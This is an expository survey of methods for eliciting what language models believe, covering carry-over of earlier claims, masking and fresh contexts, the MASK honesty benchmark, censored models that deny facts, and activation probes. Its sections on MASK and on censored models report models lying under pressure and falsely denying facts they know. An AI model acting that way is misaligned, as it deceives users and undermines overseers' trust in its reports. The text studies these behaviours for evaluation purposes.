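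The altered runs show that the model's perfect count depended on the last number written, so the count doesn't show that the model was keeping track of the records. Adding one to that number is still a reasonable way to count, and the model has no stored fact about a running count that could compete with the written number, as it does for the capital of Australia.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the users' messages in 150 real conversations. Another model checked whether these replies had wrongly taken over something from earlier in the conversation, and flagged 104 of 729 (14.3%). Only 27 replies (3.7%) repeated a false fact. More often, the reply stuck to an earlier approach when the user had asked for something else, or reused unsuitable code.

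When the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, every retested problem disappeared, so the length of the history had not caused the problems. This is partly true by definition, because a reply can't repeat a false fact from a history that no longer contains it. GPT-5.2 had not written the earlier replies, which came from logs of ChatGPT conversations. It still treated them as its own, and after one batch of unrelated text it apologised for its earlier replies.

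### Asking in a fresh context

To measure carry-over, a tester needs the model's answer without its earlier claim. The simplest way to get it is to ask in a new prompt. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method for correcting errors on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
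3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

The versions differ in what the prompt contains at step 3. In the "joint" version, the draft is still in the prompt. In the "two-step" version, the prompt contains all the questions but not the draft. In the "factored" version, each question has its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. The model was Llama 65B, and the figures are percentages of items or facts that were correct.

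| Version | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |

Removing the draft from the prompt improved scores on all three tasks, but only by three to seven points over the joint version, and the first two tasks had just 56 and 55 questions. For biographies, also comparing each claim in the draft with the separate answer raised the score to 71.4.

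Dhuliawala and colleagues also report a much larger contrast. Only about 17% of the people the model listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about them correctly. Carry-over can't account for all of the difference, because the two tasks also ask for facts in opposite directions. "Name some politicians who were born in New York" gives the place and asks for people, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" gives the person and asks for the place. Berglund and colleagues showed that a model can often retrieve a fact in only one direction. The comparison between the joint and factored versions is better evidence of carry-over, because both used the same kinds of question.

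A fresh context removes the effect of the earlier conversation, as long as the software doesn't insert notes from previous chats. But the new question can bring the claim back. For example, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" contains the word the tester wanted to remove. This is a leak, meaning text left in the prompt that can reveal a removed answer. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version scored 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The difference is small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw ChatGPT tend to agree with statements in yes/no questions whether they were right or wrong.

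Leaks can be less obvious when the model writes the question after reading its own claim. "Which harbour does Australia's parliament overlook?" doesn't mention Sydney, but it assumes the parliament is there. A tester can avoid this by writing the questions before the conversation begins.

Some questions also make little sense on their own. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' messages in real conversations were largely self-contained, so most of the others would need rewriting for a fresh context. One compromise is to keep the user's messages and replace each of the model's replies with a short placeholder. On maths problems that users revealed bit by bit, this recovered part of the accuracy that models lost when their earlier attempts were in the context. If the user has repeated one of the model's claims, though, that claim stays in the context.

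### Masking the claim in the old text

A second remedy keeps the conversation but replaces the claim with a blank. A masked language model can fill the blank directly. With an autoregressive model, the tester can score the whole text with each candidate in the blank, or show the model the text and ask for the missing word. Kumaran and colleagues masked the first answer with "xx" in their experiment, which worked well because the answer was a single letter and nothing else in the prompt depended on it.

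Longer replies are harder to clean up. Suppose the assistant wrote this, and the tester has masked the capital:

> The capital of Australia is ___. Parliament House is close to the harbour, so you can see it and the Opera House on the same day.

The user then replied, "Thanks, I'll book a flight to Sydney." The claim is gone, but the second sentence still presupposes it and the user's reply names the city. A model that writes "Sydney" in this blank may only be making the passage consistent.

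Earlier text can leak an answer without naming it or logically implying it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing as a build-up of associations, in which words already in the text strengthen the link to a wrong answer. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. By the same reasoning, a mention of the Opera House would make "Sydney" more likely, even in a sentence unrelated to Australia's capital.

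The minimum-context method, which shortens the text around a blank until the completion changes, can find leaks. The tester masks the claim, removes the other sentences one at a time, and records the probability of the old answer. Here are some invented results for the example:

| Text kept around the blank | Probability of "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Assistant's second sentence and user's reply | 0.92 |
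| User's reply only | 0.91 |
| Assistant's second sentence only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing either leak alone hardly changes the result because the other still reveals the answer, so the tester also has to remove sentences in combination. If "Sydney" is still much more likely in the masked conversation than in a fresh context, something in the remaining text probably favours it.

Leaks can also occur within the claim itself. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, mask the words of a generated answer or summary and use a small masked language model to search the source document for each word's counterpart. If no part of the source matches well, the method marks the word as a hallucination. During testing it masks only one token at a time, so the rest of a false phrase stays visible. Pseudo-log-likelihood has the same flaw with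 multi-token names.

On question answering, the method found 82.7% of the hallucinated text, but only 40.9% of what it flagged was hallucinated. In a manual check, it misjudged 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, but only 12 of 71 invented words. This is probably because a contradicting word has a close counterpart in the source. If a summary says "twenty" where the source says "fifteen", the blank still matches a number in the right sentence. The model that restores the words is not the one that wrote them, so the method tests whether the source supports a claim, not what the writing model had stored.

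Masking too much creates the opposite problem. In Huang and Chen's example, a text mentions a mouldy banana and then leaves a blank for its colour. If the tester masks the word "mouldy", a model may answer "yellow", the usual colour, although "brown" fits the original better. A tester who removes every sentence that might leak may also remove information the model needed. The completion then shows the model's default association, which for the capital of Australia could well be "Sydney".

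### Hiding and refilling words in diffusion models

An autoregressive model can't change a word it has written. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. The basic version can't change a word it has filled in, but newer versions can mask some of their words again and choose new ones.

Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, use this to update summaries of developing news. The method has three steps:

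1. A detector compares the old summary with the latest reports and scores each word by how likely it is to need changing.
2. The program masks the words with the highest scores.
3. A diffusion model fills in the masks, using the latest reports and the rest of the summary.

In the paper's example, an early summary of battery fires in Australia gives 1,800 incidents and three deaths. After later reports, the method changes the figures to 2,140 and eight and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

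Re-masking completely removes the chosen words, so the model can't copy them. But every other word stays fixed and helps determine the new ones. A diffusion model uses the text on both sides of a blank, so a sentence after the blank can reveal the old answer as easily as one before it. A claim that the detector misses also stays in place and influences the rest. The detector was trained on summaries in which a diffusion model had replaced some words, and it learned to treat every changed word as an error, even if the new word was just as accurate.

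Writing a new summary from scratch would avoid these leaks. For news, new summaries were more faithful to the reports than summaries fixed by any of the repair methods, as one would expect if the old words made the repairs less faithful. For conversations, however, the best repair method was more faithful than a new summary, so leaks can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments do not show how well re-masking would reveal stored knowledge, because the correct answers were in the reports supplied to the model and an autoregressive model had written the old summaries. In a closer test, a diffusion model would make a factual claim of its own, then mask it and fill it in again without a source text. The tester should choose which words to mask, since a detector may miss the claim.

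### Claims that come from training

All these remedies change the text the model sees but not its weights. A model may have learned during training to write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, perhaps because the mistake was common in the training text or because someone deliberately trained it on a falsehood. It can then repeat the mistake in a fresh context, in a masked conversation and after re-masking. The measured carry-over could be close to zero, since the model would give the same answer with or without its earlier claim.

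## When a model's completion and its stated answer disagree

A model that has learned a false answer in training may also have learned the correct one. To find out, a tester has to get a second answer by some method other than repeating the user's question. If the two answers differ, the tester has to decide which to trust, if either.

### Four ways to get a second reading

Suppose again that an assistant has told a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In a fresh context, a tester could try any of these:

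| Reading | Example | What the model has to do | What else can affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | Compare "Canberra" and "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" | Continue a text | How common each word is, and which words occur together |
| Neutral question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | Recognise a question and answer it | Habits of answering learned in training |
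| Requested probability | "How likely is it that Canberra is the capital? Give a number." | Judge a claim and express the judgment as a number | A leak, since the question names the answer, and poor handling of numbers |
| Choice | "I want to watch the federal parliament. Which city should I fly to?" | Recall the fact, connect it with another and apply both to a goal | Mistakes in any of these steps |

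Measuring next-word probabilities requires the least of the model. It doesn't have to identify a question, so there are fewer steps at which it could lose the right answer. But these probabilities are also the easiest to attribute to mere word association. A model that sends a visitor to Canberra to see Australia's parliament has probably used the fact that Canberra is the capital, but one that suggests Sydney may only have failed to connect the capital with the parliament.

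Practical limits matter too. Many companies do not release their models' next-word probabilities, which leaves outside testers with the other three readings.

### Completions against prompted judgments

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares next-word probabilities with models' answers to questions about the same sentences. For example, a tester can check whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs by comparing its probabilities for "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The tester can also show the model the same phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy call the model's answer a metalinguistic judgment, meaning a judgment about language.

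Hu and Levy compared direct probabilities with prompted answers on three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. With few exceptions, the direct probabilities gave the best results. The less a task and its prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly the prompted answers correlated with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

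Those models are long out of date, and the result doesn't carry over easily from grammar to facts. Most published sentences are grammatical, so in a test of grammar the likely word is usually the right one. In a test of facts, the likely word may be a common mistake, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for reasoning about chance. The first version of their study, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, called a model's reply to a multiple-choice question its "Stated Answer" and its probabilities for the possible completions its "Revealed Belief". The current version, *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, uses the terms "explicit" and "implicit" reasoning instead, and tests ten open models chosen to represent the state of the art in late 2025.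 Economists similarly distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, which often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that distinction to language models.

In one example, the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff who worked in surgical wards and among those who did not. It also included the share of staff who worked in surgical wards, 18%. A multiple-choice question followed about how likely Sam, a hospital worker, was to have anxiety. The model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, which was 11%.

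In the completion version, the model had to continue a reply that stopped just before naming Sam's most likely diagnosis. It gave "anxiety" a 99.08% probability of coming next, although burnout was the more likely diagnosis. It then correctly calculated the likelihood of each, 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still named anxiety as the most common. This looks like the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described, in which a model's later text supports its wrong first answer.

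The same pattern appeared in simpler tasks. When a text described one set of coin flips, most models usually gave the right multiple-choice answer and also favoured the most likely outcome as a completion. When the text also mentioned an earlier set of flips, the completions became much less accurate, but most models' multiple-choice answers stayed accurate. With dice, every model completed the text correctly when the clues left only one possible result, but the models often favoured an unlikely result when the clues left several.

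So in these tests the stated answer was usually right and the completion was wrong. A tester who always trusted the completion would have concluded that the models could not handle simple probabilities.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the completion task was harder. For the multiple-choice question about Sam, the model had to find the probability of only one condition, and the right figure was among the options. To complete the text correctly, it had to work out the probabilities of all three conditions and compare them, without writing anything down first. "Revealed Belief" is also a strong name for what a completion shows. "The sum of the two dice is ___" describes a single throw, and a writer could sensibly put any number from 2 to 12. If a model favours some number too much, it may be reflecting what people tend to write in such sentences rather than a mistaken view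 of dice.

Next-word probabilities can also be unstable. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that models' probabilities for multiple-choice answers fluctuate when a tester repeatedly asks for sequences of answers. Two readings can also disagree without the model hiding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared models' probabilities for statements with activation probes and found that the probes often did better only because their confidence was more appropriate when the answer was uncertain.

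### Honesty and accuracy in MASK

A wrong statement could be a mistake or a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to separate the two by first finding out what a model says when it has no reason to lie. Their test has about 1,500 examples, each built around a simple proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It works as follows:

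1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. If it is a yes/no proposition, two more questions approach it indirectly. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and records which answer each one commits to, if any.
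4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the truth, which gives accuracy.

Applied to the capital of Australia, the possible results are:

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Honest | Accurate |
| Canberra | Sydney | Lie | Accurate |
| Sydney | Sydney | Honest | Inaccurate |
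| Sydney | Canberra | Lie | Inaccurate |

The last row counts as lying even though the model's statement is true, because a person who says something they believe to be false is lying. Most definitions of lying also require an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues do not check for this separately, and instead wrote the situations so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Avoiding the question does not count as lying, so a low figure does not mean a model usually told the truth. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no clear belief in at least 27%.

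The scores showed that honesty and accuracy are different. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that only marked answers as true or false would have missed the trend in honesty.

In a check of 150 examples, the automatic results agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the test's results in 83.6% of cases. This is useful evidence that pressure caused many of the false statements, but it still relies on the model's stated answers.

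The six kinds of pressure also differ in what they test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists one as "Doubling Down", in which the model has already told a falsehood and must repeat or withdraw it. Some of the lies in this group could therefore be carried over from the earlier falsehood. In another kind, the prompt gives the model the facts privately, so the test skips the neutral questions. A false statement in that test contradicts the prompt rather than the model's stored knowledge.

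MASK's main limitation for probing knowledge is that it measures belief through stated answers. Repeating the question and asking it indirectly can catch a model that answers at random or has learned a single false phrase. But if a model gives the same false answer to all the neutral questions and again under pressure, MASK will record an honest mistake. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* raises the same problem, arguing that a model asked what it believes only has to produce a reasonable reply, which it can do without using whatever internal state holds the information.

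### Checking a stated belief against choices

A person who says there is a 10% chance of rain but cancels a picnic may not have given their real estimate, or may hate getting wet. We can't tell which from a single choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test a stated probability against many choices without knowing the person's or model's preferences.

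They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease. In a separate context, they give it the same evidence and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model is using to judge whether the patient is ill, then its decision should reveal nothing more about the patient's actual condition. Yamin and colleagues write this as

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

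where $a$ is the model's action, $\theta$ is whether the patient really has the disease, and $p$ is the stated probability. The formula means that among patients with the same $p$, the action and the disease are statistically independent. This is the conditional independence test.

In an invented example, a model that fails gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the disease. The number looks accurate because 30 of them have it.

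| Model's decision | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Rule it out | 60 | 10 (17%) |

The patients the model diagnosed were three times as likely to be ill as the others, so its decisions drew on information about the patients that was not reflected in the 30% it stated.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To find out how serious the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability, then measured how much adding the model's action improved the prediction. On average, the action reduced the error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So the stronger models' stated probabilities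 left out fairly little of the predictive information in their actions, though the results varied a lot between tasks.

Yamin and colleagues also require the choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass a test of independence alone. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, six were borderline, and Llama 4 Scout clearly violated it on the fever task.

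Some failures of the independence test may be harmless, because models often give round numbers and can give different numbers for the same case. If a model gives "30%" for two patients it would more precisely put at 27% and 33%, its actions can still distinguish between them. Similarly, two imprecise thermometers together usually give a better estimate than either one alone, even though both measure the same temperature.

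Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for disagreement between outputs by treating each one as an imperfect reading of one underlying belief. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model for a probability, two rougher judgments of likelihood, and 13 yes/no decisions, some with stated costs or betting odds.

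They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number $z$, between 0 and 1, stands for the language model's belief about the case. For each yes/no decision $j$,

$$\log \frac{P(a_j = 1)}{1 - P(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means the model answers yes, $\alpha_j$ sets how readily it does so, and $\beta_j > 0$ sets how strongly the belief affects the answer. If the model's answers were unrelated, no single value of $z$ could predict them.

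Smolin and Wilder used $z$ to predict outputs they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of outputs in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

The next question was how much of this a tester could get from the requested probability alone. They calculated

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{c_{\text{one number}} - 0.5}{c_{\text{other outputs}} - 0.5}$$

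where $c_{\text{one number}}$ is the score when $z$ comes only from the requested probability, and $c_{\text{other outputs}}$ is the score when it comes from all the outputs except the one to be predicted. If the scores were 0.87 and 0.90, for instance, the single number would recover 92.5%. For the best models, it did recover over 90%.

This weakens the case for using completions on such models. If one plain question gives nearly all the information in 15 other outputs, a tester has little reason to infer the belief indirectly, at least for predicting what the model will decide. But Smolin and Wilder did not include next-word probabilities among their readings, so they did not show that completions are worse. Their cases also concern uncertain events, where a model has to weigh evidence in the prompt, rather than facts such as the capital of Australia.

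Another experiment complicates the use of fresh contexts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A model may therefore give a different estimate in a fresh context because it reasons differently, even if its earlier claim had no effect.

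For small models, choices can be a poor guide. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small open models decisions with stated costs. In one example, giving a student unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Helping is cheaper on average whenever the chance of dropping out exceeds

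$$p^* = \frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 9\%$$

When the models answered without working through the problem first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. For example, a model might put the risk at 40% and still decide not to help. When the prompt mentioned costs, the stated probabilities also shifted by about 16–24 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence was unchanged. Further training on similar decisions reduced both problems. In a small model without that training, a choice that conflicts with a stated belief may only show that the model handled the costs badly.

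None of these tests was designed for a model that has a reason to give false answers. In Smolin and Wilder's tasks, a model has no obvious benefit from reporting a false probability. The conditional independence test can't rule out deliberate misreporting, as its creators acknowledge. A model that always acted on the same false number it reported could pass, because its choices wouldn't reveal the information it had withheld.

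### Models that deny what they know

Some widely used models have such a reason because their developers trained them to avoid or deny certain facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies open models from Chinese developers, which often refuse questions about politically sensitive subjects or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests the facts are in their weights.

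The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and chose 90 from those that a censored model answered least accurately. They collected over 1,500 relevant facts from a model without this censorship and had another model check them. They mainly tested two models from the Qwen3 family. For each question they collected ten replies and counted a fact as revealed if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. In the smaller model, ordinary questions revealed 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, the same questions revealed 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the weights.

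MASK's measure of belief would fail in this situation because a neutral question triggers the false answer. If a model gave that answer every time, MASK would record it as the model's belief, and if the answers varied, MASK would probably record no belief.

Having the model continue plain text, without the usual conversation markers, was among the most effective methods here. It also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. A plausible reason is that developers train a model to deny these facts when it replies as an assistant, and plain text doesn't put it in that role.

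But the text also presented the answer as coming from an unbiased source, so it was not a neutral cloze item. This framing may account for much of the improvement. Leaving the assistant's role was not enough, since the models became less honest when they had to continue the user's side of the conversation. Filling the prompt with ordinary, unrelated exchanges also made the models more truthful, even though they were still answering as assistants.

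No method removed all the false answers. The figures may also be too optimistic for facts a model denies more consistently, because the researchers favored questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused.

A tester may not need a completion to detect the false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether the replies were accurate. The censored models judged accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model. But when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had contained anything false, it reported errors more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

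## What would make a completion evidence of belief

A censored model may deny an event when it answers as an assistant, then describe it accurately when it continues plain text. The accurate description does not by itself show what the model believes, because the model is predicting how the text continues, and texts can be wrong.

### Predicting a text and believing it

Suppose a pamphlet argues that governments have hidden the true shape of the Earth and ends with "The Earth is ___." The best prediction is "flat". A model that writes "round" makes the sentence true but predicts the pamphlet badly. Neither answer shows what shape the model believes the Earth to be.

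A completion is evidence of belief only under an assumption about whose text the model is continuing. One way to see this is to write a word's probability as an average over the kinds of author who might have written the text so far:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{text})\,P(w \mid a, \text{text})$$

Here $a$ is a kind of author and $w$ is the next word. A model need not calculate its answer this way, but the formula describes what a good prediction must account for. Suppose there is a 70% chance that "The capital of Australia is" comes from a reference work and a 30% chance that it comes from a careless comment. If the reference work would continue with "Canberra" 98% of the time and the comment 50% of the time, the probability of "Canberra" is about 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could give other words a 16% chance because of what people write,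 even if it has no doubt about the capital.

Placing the blank in an encyclopedia article helps, because careful authors mostly write what is true, and predicting their words well requires a good estimate of the truth. But if encyclopedias share a mistake, a good prediction will repeat it. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that everything a tester includes in the prompt or leaves out can affect the answer, so no clever wording can avoid this influence and reveal what the model "really thinks".

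Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", which combine words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences and contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* that such arguments confuse a system's goal with its method. An investor may care only about profit, but still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In the same way, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict words. This shows only that a word predictor could have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann think it is largely an empirical question whether any model does.

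### Saying a sentence without asserting it

People also produce sentences they don't believe, for instance when they act in a play. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the oddity of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true at once, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. The oddity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

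In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin said them. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was reading the first half from a school worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. The classroom setting changed acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively, so most of the rise came from Robin reading the first half rather than asserting it.

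The models may have managed this by recalling a rule. Zheng and colleagues asked them which sentences Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and separately which situations Robin might be in after saying a given sentence. The two sets of answers should match, but often didn't. When asked about situations after Robin said the Moore sentence, models with reasoning on accepted between 27% and 58% of those in which they also answered that Robin would never say it. Some models mentioned Moore by name in most of their reasoning.

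Filling a blank in someone else's text is closer to reading aloud than to asserting. If an assistant tells a user that Australia's capital is Sydney and later writes "Canberra" in an encyclopedia passage, it has not contradicted itself the way a person who asserted both would have. A model that can apply a rule to judge Robin's assertions may still not follow that rule in its own.

### Four conditions for belief

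Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They wrote the conditions for internal representations, but a tester can adapt them to completions:

| Condition | What it requires | For a blank about Australia's capital |
|---|---|---|
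| Accuracy | Mostly correct on subjects where the model should know the truth | The model also fills in other well-known capitals correctly |
| Coherence | Consistent under rewording, negation and combination with other statements | "Canberra" comes first in every paraphrase, but not after "The capital of Australia is not" |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading beliefs works across subjects | Blanks of the same kind, scored in the same way, also work for chemistry and history |
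| Use | The belief helps determine what the model does | The model relies on Canberra being the capital when it plans a visit to parliament |

Accuracy is required even though beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once the method works there, the interpreter can use it to find the speaker's mistakes elsewhere. Similarly, a tester would need evidence that a type of blank works on ordinary facts before using it to conclude that a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia.

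Accuracy is not enough to show that a method detects belief. Statements that everyone agrees are true are usually also widely believed and printed in textbooks, and a method could score equally well by detecting any of these properties. In a cloze test, the true word is usually also the likely one, so the most informative items are those where the true word is unlikely.

A tester can check a model's coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gives both "even" and "odd" a 90% chance is incoherent. Coherence is not enough by itself, since a flat-earth pamphlet can be perfectly consistent. BERT failed even this weak test when it completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

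Whether a model uses a representation is the hardest condition to check, because what the model does also depends on its aims. Accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving as for informing. The clearest test is to alter the representation and see whether the model's behavior changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that representation. A tester who has only completions can't run this experiment and can only check whether the completions agree with the model's choices.

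People's beliefs are also fairly stable over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of models, but suggest it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to persist when a conversation introduces new information. By that standard, an answer that changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney" only because of carry-over would be a poor candidate for a belief.

### Training an activation probe

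Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside a model, where researchers can see every number, because its behaviour offers limited evidence. The usual instrument is an activation probe. To make a simple one, researchers

1. collect statements they know to be true or false
2. run each through the model and record its internal state at one layer, usually at the last token, since only that token's state can reflect the whole statement
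3. fit a classifier that predicts the label from the recorded state
4. test the classifier on statements it has not seen.

A linear probe calculates

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are what the probe learns. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the further a state lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true. The probe never sees the words. Its output is not necessarily the model's own confidence, because training rewards the probe for matching the labels.

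Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a type of probe developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, using the model LLaMA 30B. The probes did well on new subjects, but five of six did worse than chance on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

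They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes met both conditions but classified only 50–57% of statements correctly, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Some had only learned to detect the word "not". This happens because many properties fit the formula as well as truth does. For example, the probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is also one.

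Later work answered part of this criticism. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers in 2024 explained the failures on negation by finding that models represent truth along two directions rather than one. Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, but probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets generalised well. The paper itself argues that some truth directions apply to every subject and others only to one.

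Probes also have trouble generalising. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that they generalise much worse when judging a statement takes even a few steps. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, ACL 2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions on the internal states of autoregressive models. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting their internal states along a probe's direction reliably changed their later behaviour, which is evidence for the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the components that move information between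 tokens.

This is the best evidence so far that models have something belief-like. But it concerns internal states, so it does not show that completions express them. A model could meet all four conditions internally and still write "flat" in the pamphlet.

### When the probe and the output disagree

If a probe classifies "Canberra" as correct while the model writes "Sydney", the model may seem to be hiding what it knows. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such disagreements can arise:

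| Kind of disagreement | Probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Unsure | Confident and wrong |
| "Deception" | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
| Heterogeneity | Better on some questions | Better on others |

Only the second kind resembles a person who knows one thing and says another, and even then Liu and colleagues do not claim that the model intends to deceive. They compared outputs and probes on three sets of questions, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old. These are the results for GPT-J:

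| Questions | Output correct | Probe correct | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On the first two sets, the probe and the output rarely gave confident but opposite answers. The true-or-false claims produced many "deception" cases, but also many in which the probe was wrong. The model's outputs on these claims were no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would have changed the pattern. Combining the probe and the output improved results on science questions, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

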